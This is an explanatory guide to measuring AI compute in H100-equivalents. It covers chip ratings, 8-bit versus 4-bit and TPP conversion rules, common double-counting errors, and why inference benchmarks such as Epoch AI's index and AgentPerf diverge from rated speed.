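# AI compute measured in H100-equivalents, and how much the US, China, the Gulf states, the UK and France will have by 2028

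## What is AI compute, and why is it counted in H100s?

AI compute is the computing power used to build and operate artificial intelligence models. It comes from AI chips, processors designed for the arithmetic inside those models, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. The American firm Nvidia sells the most AI compute, and Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design rival chips. Because these chips differ widely in speed, analysts who compare companies or countries usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. A country with a million H100e may have only other kinds of chips. Much of the public data in this unit comes from one research group, Epoch AI, so the figures depend heavily on that group's choices.

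Governments have the most at stake in national totals. The United States restricts which AI chips its companies may sell abroad, and an official ruling on a sale of, say, 100,000 chips will want to know how much they would add to what the buyer's country already has. Several governments also impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes. Smaller countries more often have to decide whether to build data centres at home or rent capacity abroad, and how much electricity to set aside. Outside government, investors read these numbers, and the think tank IFP projects future computing needs to argue for changes in US infrastructure policy. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware part of a scenario about the next few years of AI, gives its figures in H100e.

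### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. To answer a question, the software turns the words into numbers, multiplies them by the weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers. The steps are simple but numerous, and most don't depend on one another, so a chip can carry out thousands at once. A CPU, the main processor in a laptop, is good at long chains of varied instructions. An AI chip trades much of that versatility for a huge number of small arithmetic units working side by side.

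The usual measure of a chip's speed is operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. Engineers often write this as FLOP/s, for floating-point operations per second; "floating-point" is a way of storing numbers that allows for fractions. The version of the H100 that analysts use for comparison has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Developers use this speed for two jobs, training and inference. Training sets the model's weights. The software runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Inference means running the model without changing its weights, which happens every time someone uses the product. Each use takes far less computation than a training run, but the total depends on how many people use the model and how long its answers are.

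Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* illustrates the size of a training run with Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Training it took around 500 trillion trillion operations. A 2024 iPad Pro, which can do 38 trillion operations per second, would need about 400,000 years to do that many. By the same calculation, one H100 would need about 8,000 years. The roughly 100,000 H100e that xAI used would need about a month at full rated speed, which no real cluster sustains.

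Every rating of this kind also depends on the number format, which is how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to store each number. Eight bits can represent 256 different values, and sixteen can represent 65,536. More bits give more precision but need more storage and processing. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. AI developers have found that models work surprisingly well with less precise numbers. According to Epoch AI, the common formats have shrunk over the years from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and there is little room to shrink them further.

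One chip therefore has several ratings. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both are sparse ratings, which assume data with many zeros that the chip can skip. The dense ratings, which apply to ordinary data, are half as high, so the 8-bit one is 1,979 trillion. Because that is also the sparse 16-bit rating, anyone who copies the number without its label can be wrong by a factor of two.

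### Memory, servers and data centres

An AI chip can't start multiplying until a model's weights reach the processor from the memory beside it, and its arithmetic units sit idle in the meantime. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind that manufacturers stack in layers. Both the amount of data the memory can hold and the speed at which the processor can read it matter.

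A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes and reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the weights once. In the simplest arrangement, a language model needs one such pass for each word or piece of a word it writes, which limits each user to about 48 pieces a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. Operators keep the arithmetic units busy by serving many users in the same pass. The H200, the H100's 2024 update, also counts as exactly one H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the H200's larger memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, as the main difference between the two chips. The H200 also reads faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, which raises the limit to about 69 pieces a second.

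The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also limits how many AI chips can be made, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's HBM. A country that can't buy HBM will struggle to make competitive AI chips, even if it can make the processors.

Large models need many chips. Manufacturers mount AI chips in servers with CPUs and networking equipment, then stack the servers in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, is a little over two metres tall and holds 72 Blackwell-generation chips. Its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times the load of a typical rack outside AI. An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, filled with racks like this and the cooling and electrical equipment they need.

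All this surrounding equipment also uses power. A Blackwell chip in one of these racks is rated at about 1,200 watts. Adding its share of the server brings that to roughly 1,830 watts, and adding its share of the other computing equipment brings it to about 2,090. Both figures use the factors in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 40 per cent, so the site needs 2,500 to 2,900 watts of capacity for each chip. When a company announces a "one gigawatt" data centre, the number of chips it can hold depends heavily on which of these levels the company means.

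The largest sites have grown quickly. In August 2024, the largest that Epoch AI had found was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. By June 2025, the largest was a site in Indiana with 300,000 H100e, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic.

### Why not simply count chips?

AI compute is counted in H100s because even chips from the same company and year can differ in speed by more than a factor of ten. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates, rounded, for six kinds of chip sold in the first quarter of 2025.

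| Chip | Chips sold | Total in H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 521,000 | 1,316,000 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 329,000 | 329,000 | 1.00 |
| Google TPU v6e | 405,000 | 376,000 | 0.93 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 115,000 | 0.77 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 425,000 | 286,000 | 0.67 |
| Nvidia H20 | 362,000 | 54,000 | 0.15 |

The H20 is a chip that Nvidia made for China, with its arithmetic speed cut to satisfy US export rules. Nvidia sold 70 per cent as many H20s as B200s that quarter, but the H20s provided only 4 per cent as much computing power, since it takes about 17 of them to match one B200. Comparing countries by number of chips would therefore overstate the computing power of those with slower chips, which are likely to be countries subject to export controls, such as China.

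Raw chip counts also understate the growth of compute over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that in the largest AI systems, the number of chips and the performance of each chip had both grown about 1.6-fold a year. Total performance therefore grew roughly 2.5-fold a year, but a chip count would show only the 1.6-fold growth in the number of chips.

The word "chip" is ambiguous. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported shipments of six million Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, the family of chips from which Nvidia's AI chips descend). He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so by the usual count the figure was three million (You et al.). Nvidia also sells a "superchip", the GB200, that contains two B200 chips, so the 72-chip rack can also be described as a 36-chip rack. Counting in H100e doesn't remove this ambiguity,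 but whoever does the conversion has to decide what they are counting.

Compute could be counted directly in operations per second, but a million H100e is about two billion trillion operations per second, a number few people have a feel for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives this as its reason for using a reference chip, and says it picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. There is no technical reason to prefer the H100, since using another chip would rescale every total without changing any country's share. The choice of number format could, in principle, change the shares. Epoch AI compares chips on dense 8-bit operations, on the understanding that 8-bit formats are now widely used for running models and for training at the major developers.

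Compute is still counted in H100s, even though the H100 is no longer Nvidia's newest chip. Epoch AI estimates that combined sales of the H100 and H200 peaked at around 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to about 127,000 a year later. Nvidia has since begun shipping Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

### Stock, additions and the meaning of "by 2028"

A country's stock of compute is everything it has at a given date, and its annual additions are what it gained during one year. The two are closer in size for AI compute than in a slow-growing industry. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold, and the latest two years' chips make up 84 per cent. Losing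 old chips to wear therefore reduces the total only slightly, but a country shut out of the market for two years falls far behind, even if it keeps every chip it had.

A second source of confusion is when a chip starts to count. A company or government usually begins by announcing a site and a number of chips or gigawatts, but the site may be scaled back or never built. Crusoe, for example, recently cut its planned Goodnight data centre in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Epoch AI's data centre records leave out a planned site until construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. The chips then have to be delivered, installed and switched on. Even after that, they don't run at full capacity all the time. Epoch AI says average power use at large AI data centres is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

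Sales figures count chips at delivery, before they are running. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia books the sale, most likely after about one quarter. Because the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a lag of one quarter means that only about 80 per cent of the compute sold to date is running, and a lag of two quarters means 63 per cent. Analysts who agree on every sale could therefore publish totals that differ by a third.

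With this much growth, "by 2028" can mean quite different amounts of compute. Suppose that the world, or a country, adds an amount F of compute in 2026, and that additions grow 2.5-fold each year, to 2.5F in 2027 and 6.25F in 2028. The total added since the start of 2026 is then 3.5F when 2028 begins and 9.75F when it ends, nearly three times as much. Chips from before 2026 add about 0.67F at the same growth rate, which makes the totals 4.2F and 10.4F, still 2.5 times apart. "By 2028" could also refer to only the chips that arrive during 2028, which is 6.25F, or to all the chips running at the end of 2028, which is about 8.3F if chips start running a quarter of a year after they arrive.

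All of these are defensible, and forecasters often don't say which one they mean. Here, "by 2028" means the end of 2028 unless a source gives another date.

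## How is a mixed fleet converted into H100-equivalents?

To convert a mixed fleet, an analyst divides each chip's rated peak speed by the H100's, multiplies by the number of chips of that type, and adds up the results. If a fleet has n₁ chips rated at r₁, n₂ chips rated at r₂ and so on, and R is the H100's own rating, then:

H100e = n₁ × (r₁ ÷ R) + n₂ × (r₂ ÷ R) + …

The accuracy of the sum depends on the ratings, which must all use the same number format and should all measure dense throughput. Each rating must also describe the same object the analyst counted, which is easy to get wrong for chips made from two pieces of silicon.

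Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit operations, which makes R 1,979 trillion per second. It says the choice of format rarely matters, because halving the bits usually doubles a chip's speed. The 8-bit numbers can be floating-point or integer. Epoch AI scores the A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, by its integer rating of 624 trillion, which makes it worth 0.32 of an H100.

China's purchases in the year to October 2023 are an example of the conversion. Nvidia was then selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower networking but about the same arithmetic speed. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The A800s convert to 38,000 H100e and the H800s to 116,000.

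### A worked example

Suppose a company owns 550,000 chips of five kinds. The table converts them into H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's rule. In the table, "GB200" means one B200 chip installed in a GB200 system. If that row instead counted 50,000 two-chip GB200 superchips, its H100-equivalent total would double.

| Chip | Number | Dense 8-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
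|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2.53 | 126,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 100,000 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 233,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 100,000 | 296 | 0.15 | 15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 200,000 | about 1,520 | 0.77 | 154,000 |
| Total | 550,000 | | 1.14 (average) | 628,000 |

The Huawei chips are the largest group, at 36 per cent of the chips, but supply 24 per cent of the compute. The TPUs supply 37 per cent of the compute with half as many chips. Selling all 100,000 H20s would reduce the company's computing power by 2 per cent.

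Two of these ratings are less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI found no published 8-bit rating for the 910C, so it assumes the chip runs about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. Reports put the 16-bit speed at 780 to 800 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI's range for the 8-bit speed is therefore 1,500 to 1,600 trillion, which makes this fleet's 910Cs equal to between 152,000 and 162,000 H100e. The table uses 0.77, the ratio in Epoch AI's sales data.

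Nvidia rates a B200 about 10 per cent higher in a GB200 system than in an ordinary server, where its dense 8-bit peak is 4,500 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI applies the higher figure to all B200s because most of them go into GB200 systems. That's reasonable for world totals but may overstate a particular buyer's compute. If this company had put its 50,000 chips in ordinary servers, they would come to 114,000 H100e.

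### Does the number format change the answer?

Converting with dense 16-bit ratings hardly changes the result for this fleet. The formula stays the same, but R, the H100's rating, halves to 989 trillion. The GB200's rating also halves, from 5,000 trillion to 2,500 trillion, so its ratio to the H100 stays at 2.53.

To calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, the analyst multiplies its rating in each number format by the number of bits in that format and keeps the highest product, according to Epoch AI's guide to its hardware database. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A GB200 scores 40,000 with either its 8-bit rating (5,000 × 8) or its 4-bit rating (10,000 × 4). Dividing 40,000 by 15,800 gives 2.53 again.

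The company's fleet comes to 632,000 H100e by either method, against 628,000 by Epoch AI's rule. The difference comes entirely from the 910C, whose ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.79 if its 16-bit rating is 780 trillion. The next table gives ratios for more chips. The 8-bit column uses Epoch AI's estimates, except for the H100, which is 1.00 by definition. The other two columns show each chip's published rating divided by the H100's.

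| Chip | 8-bit | 16-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, A800 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H100, H200, H800 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |
| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
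| AMD MI300X | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Most chips' H100-equivalent values barely change from one rule to another, and the exceptions have different causes. Google's TPU v4 loses half its value under the 8-bit rule because it performs 275 trillion operations per second in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats. This matters little today because Google stopped buying the chip in 2023.

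The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, has three possible H100 ratios because its published ratings contradict one another. Epoch AI collected reports of 512 trillion operations per second in 8-bit, 345 trillion in 16-bit, and a TPP of 4,493. Chips usually run twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the 16-bit figure would imply an 8-bit rating of 690 trillion. Epoch AI uses 512 trillion and treats the result as uncertain. It estimates that Cambricon sold about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, which is equivalent to 29,000 H100e by the 8-bit rating or 38,000 by the 16-bit rating. Conversions for Chinese chips have this extra uncertainty more often than conversions for American ones because Chinese chipmakers publish less.

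### The B300 problem

The GB300 row is the one that can change a national total. It refers to the B300, which Nvidia began selling in mid-2025 as an update to the B200. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, the update raised 4-bit speed by half and left 8-bit and 16-bit speeds unchanged. A B300 in an ordinary server therefore has a dense peak of 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its 4-bit speed is three times its 8-bit speed, rather than the usual two.

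As a result, the methods no longer agree. With the same 10 per cent uplift as before, a chip in a GB300 system is rated at about 15,000 for 4-bit operations and 5,000 for 8-bit. Multiplying each rating by its bit length gives 60,000 and 40,000, and TPP is the higher of the two. The chip is therefore worth 3.79 H100e by TPP and 2.53 by the 8-bit rule. If the company in the example had bought 50,000 GB300s instead of its GB200s, its total would still be 628,000 H100e by Epoch AI's rule, but 695,000 by TPP.

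The effect on actual sales is larger, because Nvidia moved quickly to the new chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold chips totalling 2.37 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, including 541,000 B300s. Recalculating the B300s by TPP raises that total by 29 per cent, to 3.06 million. Huawei's sales that quarter then equal about 4.4 per cent of Nvidia's, instead of 5.6 per cent.

One could also compare a chip's raw 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, since the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic. A GB300 would then be worth 7.6 H100e. This choice more than doubles the US advantage over China in IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Assuming no exports and no smuggling, IFP estimated that the United States would gain 21 times as much AI compute as China from chips made in 2026 if Blackwell chips were counted at their 8-bit speed, and 49 times as much at their 4-bit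 speed.

IFP thought the lower figure better described practice at the time. In December 2025, it knew of no leading company using the B300's extra 4-bit speed to train large models. It also pointed out that an H100 or H200 can get part of the benefit when running a model by storing the weights as 4-bit numbers and doing the arithmetic in 8-bit. The case for the higher figure gets stronger as developers learn to do more of the arithmetic in 4-bit.

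TPP rates a GB300 at 3.79 H100s because it counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. That figure falls between the other two answers, but it doesn't match the speed-up on any particular job. Replacing an H100 with a GB300 gives a developer 2.53 times the peak speed if the work stays in 8-bit, and 7.6 times if all the arithmetic moves to 4-bit. TPP's convention is sensible for a regulator who wants a single threshold, but it is a poor guide to what the chip's owner can do. For comparing national fleets, the 8-bit rule seems the better default, provided the analyst also says how many of the chips have this extra 4-bit speed.

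Mixing formats can also inflate estimates of GPU progress. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the progress of Nvidia's data-centre chips within each format. They criticise "Huang's law", a popular claim about the pace of GPU progress, for comparing older chips in 16-bit with newer ones in 4-bit. That comparison gives a rate of progress nearly double their own, and the gain from using fewer bits can't continue forever.

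Epoch AI doesn't always use the same measure. Its sales data follow the 8-bit rule. Its analysis of chip performance per dollar uses the same sales data but measures performance by TPP, so a GB300 there counts for about 1.5 times as much as a GB200. It is less clear which measure its 2026 report on Huawei uses. In the main text, Epoch AI describes the conversion to H100e as based on TPP, but in a footnote it gives the dense 8-bit rule, with 16-bit ratings for the 910C.

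This makes no difference for Huawei's newer chips. The Ascend 950, rated at 1,000 trillion operations per second in 8-bit and 2,000 trillion in 4-bit, is worth 0.51 H100e either way. The ambiguity affects Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI converts an estimated 5.9 million of them sold in 2026, mainly B300s and the newer Rubin, into 23 million H100e.

That is an average of 3.9 H100e per chip, which either rule could have produced. Rubin has a dense 4-bit peak of 35,000 trillion operations per second, according to SemiAnalysis, so it is worth about 8.8 H100e by TPP. If its 8-bit speed is half that, as on the GB200, it is also worth about 8.8 under the 8-bit rule. An average of 3.9 would then mean that Rubins make up between a fifth and a quarter of the fleet under the 8-bit rule, or less than a tenth under TPP. Until it is clear which rule applies, it isn't safe to subtract a total in one Epoch AI publication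 from a total in the other, or to join them into one series.

### Sparse ratings and double-counted dies

Most badly wrong conversions come from two simpler mistakes, each of which doubles the result. One is dividing a chip's sparse rating by the H100's dense rating. Nvidia's headline figures are sparse ratings, which apply only when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. SemiAnalysis describes this as a feature "which no one uses".

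A GB200's sparse 8-bit rating is 10,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's dense rating of 1,979 trillion makes each GB200 worth 5.05 H100e, so the example company's 50,000 GB200s come to 253,000 H100e instead of 126,000. The mistake is easy to miss because 10,000 trillion is also the GB200's correct dense rating in 4-bit. Dividing sparse by sparse would give the right result here, since the factor of two cancels.

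The same mistake can also halve a chip's value, which tends to happen to chips from Nvidia's competitors. If someone mistakes the H100's sparse 16-bit rating of 1,979 trillion for the dense one and divides the 910C's 780 trillion by it, they will get 0.39 instead of 0.79. The company's 200,000 Huawei chips would then count as 79,000 H100e instead of 158,000. An analyst who made the mistake in both directions would overstate the GB200 relative to the 910C by a factor of four.

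Nvidia advertises an "effective" 4-bit speed of 50,000 trillion operations per second for Rubin, in addition to the dense figure of 35,000 trillion. The higher figure depends on a feature that replaces the old kind of sparsity. Measured by TPP, it would make each Rubin worth 12.6 H100e instead of 8.8.

The other mistake is to multiply the ratings above, which are for whole packages, by a number of dies, the pieces of silicon inside a package. Each B200 or B300 package holds two dies, so this doubles the total. Jensen Huang's figure of six million Blackwell GPUs was a count of dies. If all were B200s, multiplying by the package rating of 2.53 would give 15 million H100e, when the correct total is 7.6 million. A count of dies gives the correct total when multiplied by the rating per die, which is 1.26 H100e for a B200.

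Nvidia has made it easier to confuse dies with packages by changing how it names its racks. In 2025 it announced the standard Rubin rack as the "NVL144", after its 144 dies, but in 2026 it renamed the same rack the "NVL72", after its 72 packages. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap*, which uses the old name, lists 72 packages in the rack, or about 640 H100e at 8.8 each. Anyone who reads an old plan for a thousand NVL144 racks as 144,000 packages will count nearly 1.3 million H100e, twice the correct figure. Huawei's 910C also has two dies, so anyone estimating from a factory's output of dies has to halve that number before multiplying by 0.77.

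Dividing a published total by the number of chips is a quick way to catch both mistakes. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the chip company Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, totaling 2 million H100e. That is 2.5 H100e per chip, close to the TPU v7's 2.33, and the small excess could come from rounding or newer models. An average near 5 would have been a reason to check the ratings and the count.

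## How well does the count reflect what the chips can do?

The H100e count is a fair guide to how much training a fleet can do, but a poor guide to how many people or AI agents it can serve. A GB300 (one B300 chip in a rack of 72) is worth 2.53 H100s by rated 8-bit speed, but about 25 by an index built for running agents, which work through long tasks in many steps. Rated speed measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic, while real work also depends on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, how much data fits there, how quickly chips exchange results, and how good the software is.

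### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model runs in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, so it uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, called decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. The chip has to fetch the weights again for every token.

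An H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. An 8-bit weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip needs about 295 tokens in each pass to keep its arithmetic units busy. A long prompt easily supplies that many. During decode, each user supplies only one token per pass, so the operator would need about 295 users in the same pass.

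Serving all those users also takes memory, because the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for every new one. This store is called the KV cache. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights leaves 10 gigabytes of an H100's memory for the cache, and 71 gigabytes of an H200's. Both chips count as one H100e, but the H200 can store seven times as much conversation. The difference shrinks to a factor of 1.9 if the operator spreads the model over eight chips, since each then holds only an eighth of the weights.

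### The H20

The H20, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China, counts as 0.15 H100e. But it has more memory than an H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and 1.19 times the memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second against 3.35).

The table shows how long each chip would take to serve a single user with the same 70-billion-weight model. Both chips would take longer in practice, because the table uses the rated arithmetic speed for prefill and the rated memory speed for decode.

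| Stage | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Writing a 600-token answer | 12.5 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| Total | 13.2 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

The H20 runs at 87 per cent of the H100's speed here, and it would finish first with a much shorter prompt. In decode, the H20 stays ahead until about 44 users share each pass, by which point its arithmetic speed is the bottleneck. Beyond about 295 users, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast, which is the ratio of the chips' rated speeds. Long conversations help the H20 because the chips must also read each user's cache from memory, which the H20 does faster.

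An H20 can therefore do the work of anywhere from 0.15 to about 1.2 H100s, depending on the job. Owners can get more from their H20s by using them for decode and other chips for prefill. Operators of large systems often run the two stages on separate groups of chips, though usually chips of the same type.

### Links between chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the links between chips matter as well. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that several benchmarks use, has about 1.6 trillion weights, according to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). At 4 bits each, the weights fill 800 gigabytes. Chips with fast links can share one copy and use the remaining memory for users' conversations. The table shows this calculation for three systems, using SemiAnalysis' figure of 268 gigabytes of usable memory for the B300.

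| Linked group | Total memory (gigabytes) | Left for conversations, per chip (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H200s | 1,128 | 41 |
| Server with 8 B300s | 2,144 | 168 |
| Rack with 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 19,296 | 257 |

A B300 in the rack has six times as much room for conversations as an H200, although its total memory is less than twice as large. It also has 50% more room for conversations than a B300 in an eight-chip server. In practice, operators duplicate parts of the model across a rack, which reduces the advantage. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold the model.

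The H100e count leaves out nearly all of this. By Nvidia's 8-bit ratings, a B300 counts as 2.27 H100e in the server and 2.53 in the rack.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced a separate measure for inference, the Inference Performance Index, on 9 November (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index estimates how much of a fixed set of agentic work each chip can handle, in GB300-equivalents. It accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second.

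Holding the workload constant matters because serving more requests at once raises a chip's total output but slows each user's answer. In November, the industry consortium MLCommons published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, it produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same class of system produced 804 tokens per second, or 161 for each user. These figures come from Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Anyone comparing two chips by total output could get almost any ratio by changing how many requests each one serves at once.

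Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 and about 1.9 times that of a B300 in an eight-chip server. Dividing 25 by 1.9 gives about 13 H100s for each B300 in that server.

| Chip | Worth in H100s, by 8-bit speed | Worth in H100s, by the index |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B300 in an eight-chip server | 2.27 | about 13 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | about 25 |

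The GB300's 25-fold advantage over the H100 is larger than its advantage in any single specification. It has 3.4 times the memory and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, and even its 4-bit speed is only 7.6 times the H100's 8-bit speed. These advantages compound because a system can serve more users only with the capacity left after fitting the model and answering quickly enough. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the model, and would be much lower for a small one that fits comfortably on an H100.

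Suppose two countries each have a million H100e, one with a million H100s and the other with 395,000 GB300s. Their rated training capacity is the same, but by the index the second country could run nearly ten times as many agents.

World totals show the same shift. Li's follow-up of 18 November, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with Epoch AI's chip sales data. Agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, so the average H100e in the world's fleet could handle about 77 per cent more agentic work than a year earlier. Projecting that gain forward to 2028 would be risky, because some of it probably came from the move from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks, and the standard Rubin rack also has 72 chips.

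### What the benchmarks measured

The index is estimated from a model of the hardware. Two benchmarks published in 2026 test real systems and also show gaps far larger than the H100e ratios.

AgentPerf measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in public software projects (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). A session can last up to 200 turns, and the average request contains about 27,000 tokens of input. The software doubles the number of simulated agents until the system misses a target, then narrows the range to find the highest number that passes.

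For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target is 20 tokens per second, with the first token arriving within ten seconds. The hardest is 180 tokens per second, with the first token arriving within three seconds. Three-quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95 per cent must receive their first token within the time limit.

In the first results, a GB300 served 57.5 agents and an H200 served 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. The GB300 thus served 41 times as many agents, although its H100e rating is only 2.53 times as high. Per megawatt of chip power, the GB300 served 61,400 agents and the H200 served 2,600, a ratio of 24. This ratio is lower because the GB300 uses more electricity. Dividing agents per chip by agents per megawatt gives about 940 watts for the GB300 and 540 for the H200.

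Part of the gap comes from tuning. Nvidia submitted the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. A well-tuned H200 would probably serve more than 1.4 agents, but it would need to serve about 23 to bring the ratio down to 2.53.

SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark uses longer sessions. Quilici and colleagues collected 393 anonymous records of their own company's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AgentX replays the requests in those records on their original schedule, with varying numbers of simultaneous users. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output.

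This workload has much more input than output, and most of the input repeats earlier turns of the session. A system with enough memory can take the repeated part from the cache instead of processing it again, so memory capacity matters as well as arithmetic speed, even in the prefill stage.

The B200 and B300 show the effect of memory, since they have the same 8-bit speed but the B300 has about 50 per cent more memory. In AgentX, a group of B300s could hold about 43 million tokens of conversation in its high-bandwidth memory, against 22 million for the B200s. When the B300s served 384 sessions, 91 per cent of the input was already in that memory. When the B200s served 196 sessions, 73 per cent was there and nearly 20 per cent was in slower memory elsewhere in the server. But the B300 costs more, and Quilici and colleagues found that the two were quite similar once they adjusted for cost.

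The results vary a lot by model. On AgentX, NVIDIA reports that the GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much on the larger Kimi K3. Quilici and colleagues point out that some of the 80-fold gap exists because developers had put little effort into tuning Kimi K3's software for the H100 and H200 generation. On MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights, ordinary B200 and B300 servers produce more output per dollar than the rack systems.

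### Software, utilisation and failures

A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, but better software can raise a chip's output by a larger factor. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, on the same B200 chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, WEKA and Nebius got 3.7 times the output from an eight-chip B300 server by adding shared storage for cached conversations. Without it, 60 per cent of the server's prefill work was recomputing text it had already processed.

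Training also runs well below the chips' rated peak speed. Meta reported using 38 to 43 per cent of the peak 16-bit speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. The remaining time went on communication, memory access and waiting. Since the H100e count uses the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, Meta got about a fifth of the operations the count implies.

Meta's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. It still made progress more than 90 per cent of the time because the software saved its state regularly and could restart quickly.

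Losses like these distort a comparison between countries only if they differ between fleets, as they do when one country's chips have less mature software or fail more often. A fleet that achieves 20 per cent of its peak speed does half as much training as one with the same H100e total that achieves 40 per cent.

### When to use which measure

Epoch AI calls the H100e an "imperfect proxy" but defends operations per second as the most useful single measure, because AI chips are built to perform operations. Anyone can also check a conversion against public specifications, and the result doesn't change when software improves. Benchmark results, by contrast, go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis saw set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after the model's release.

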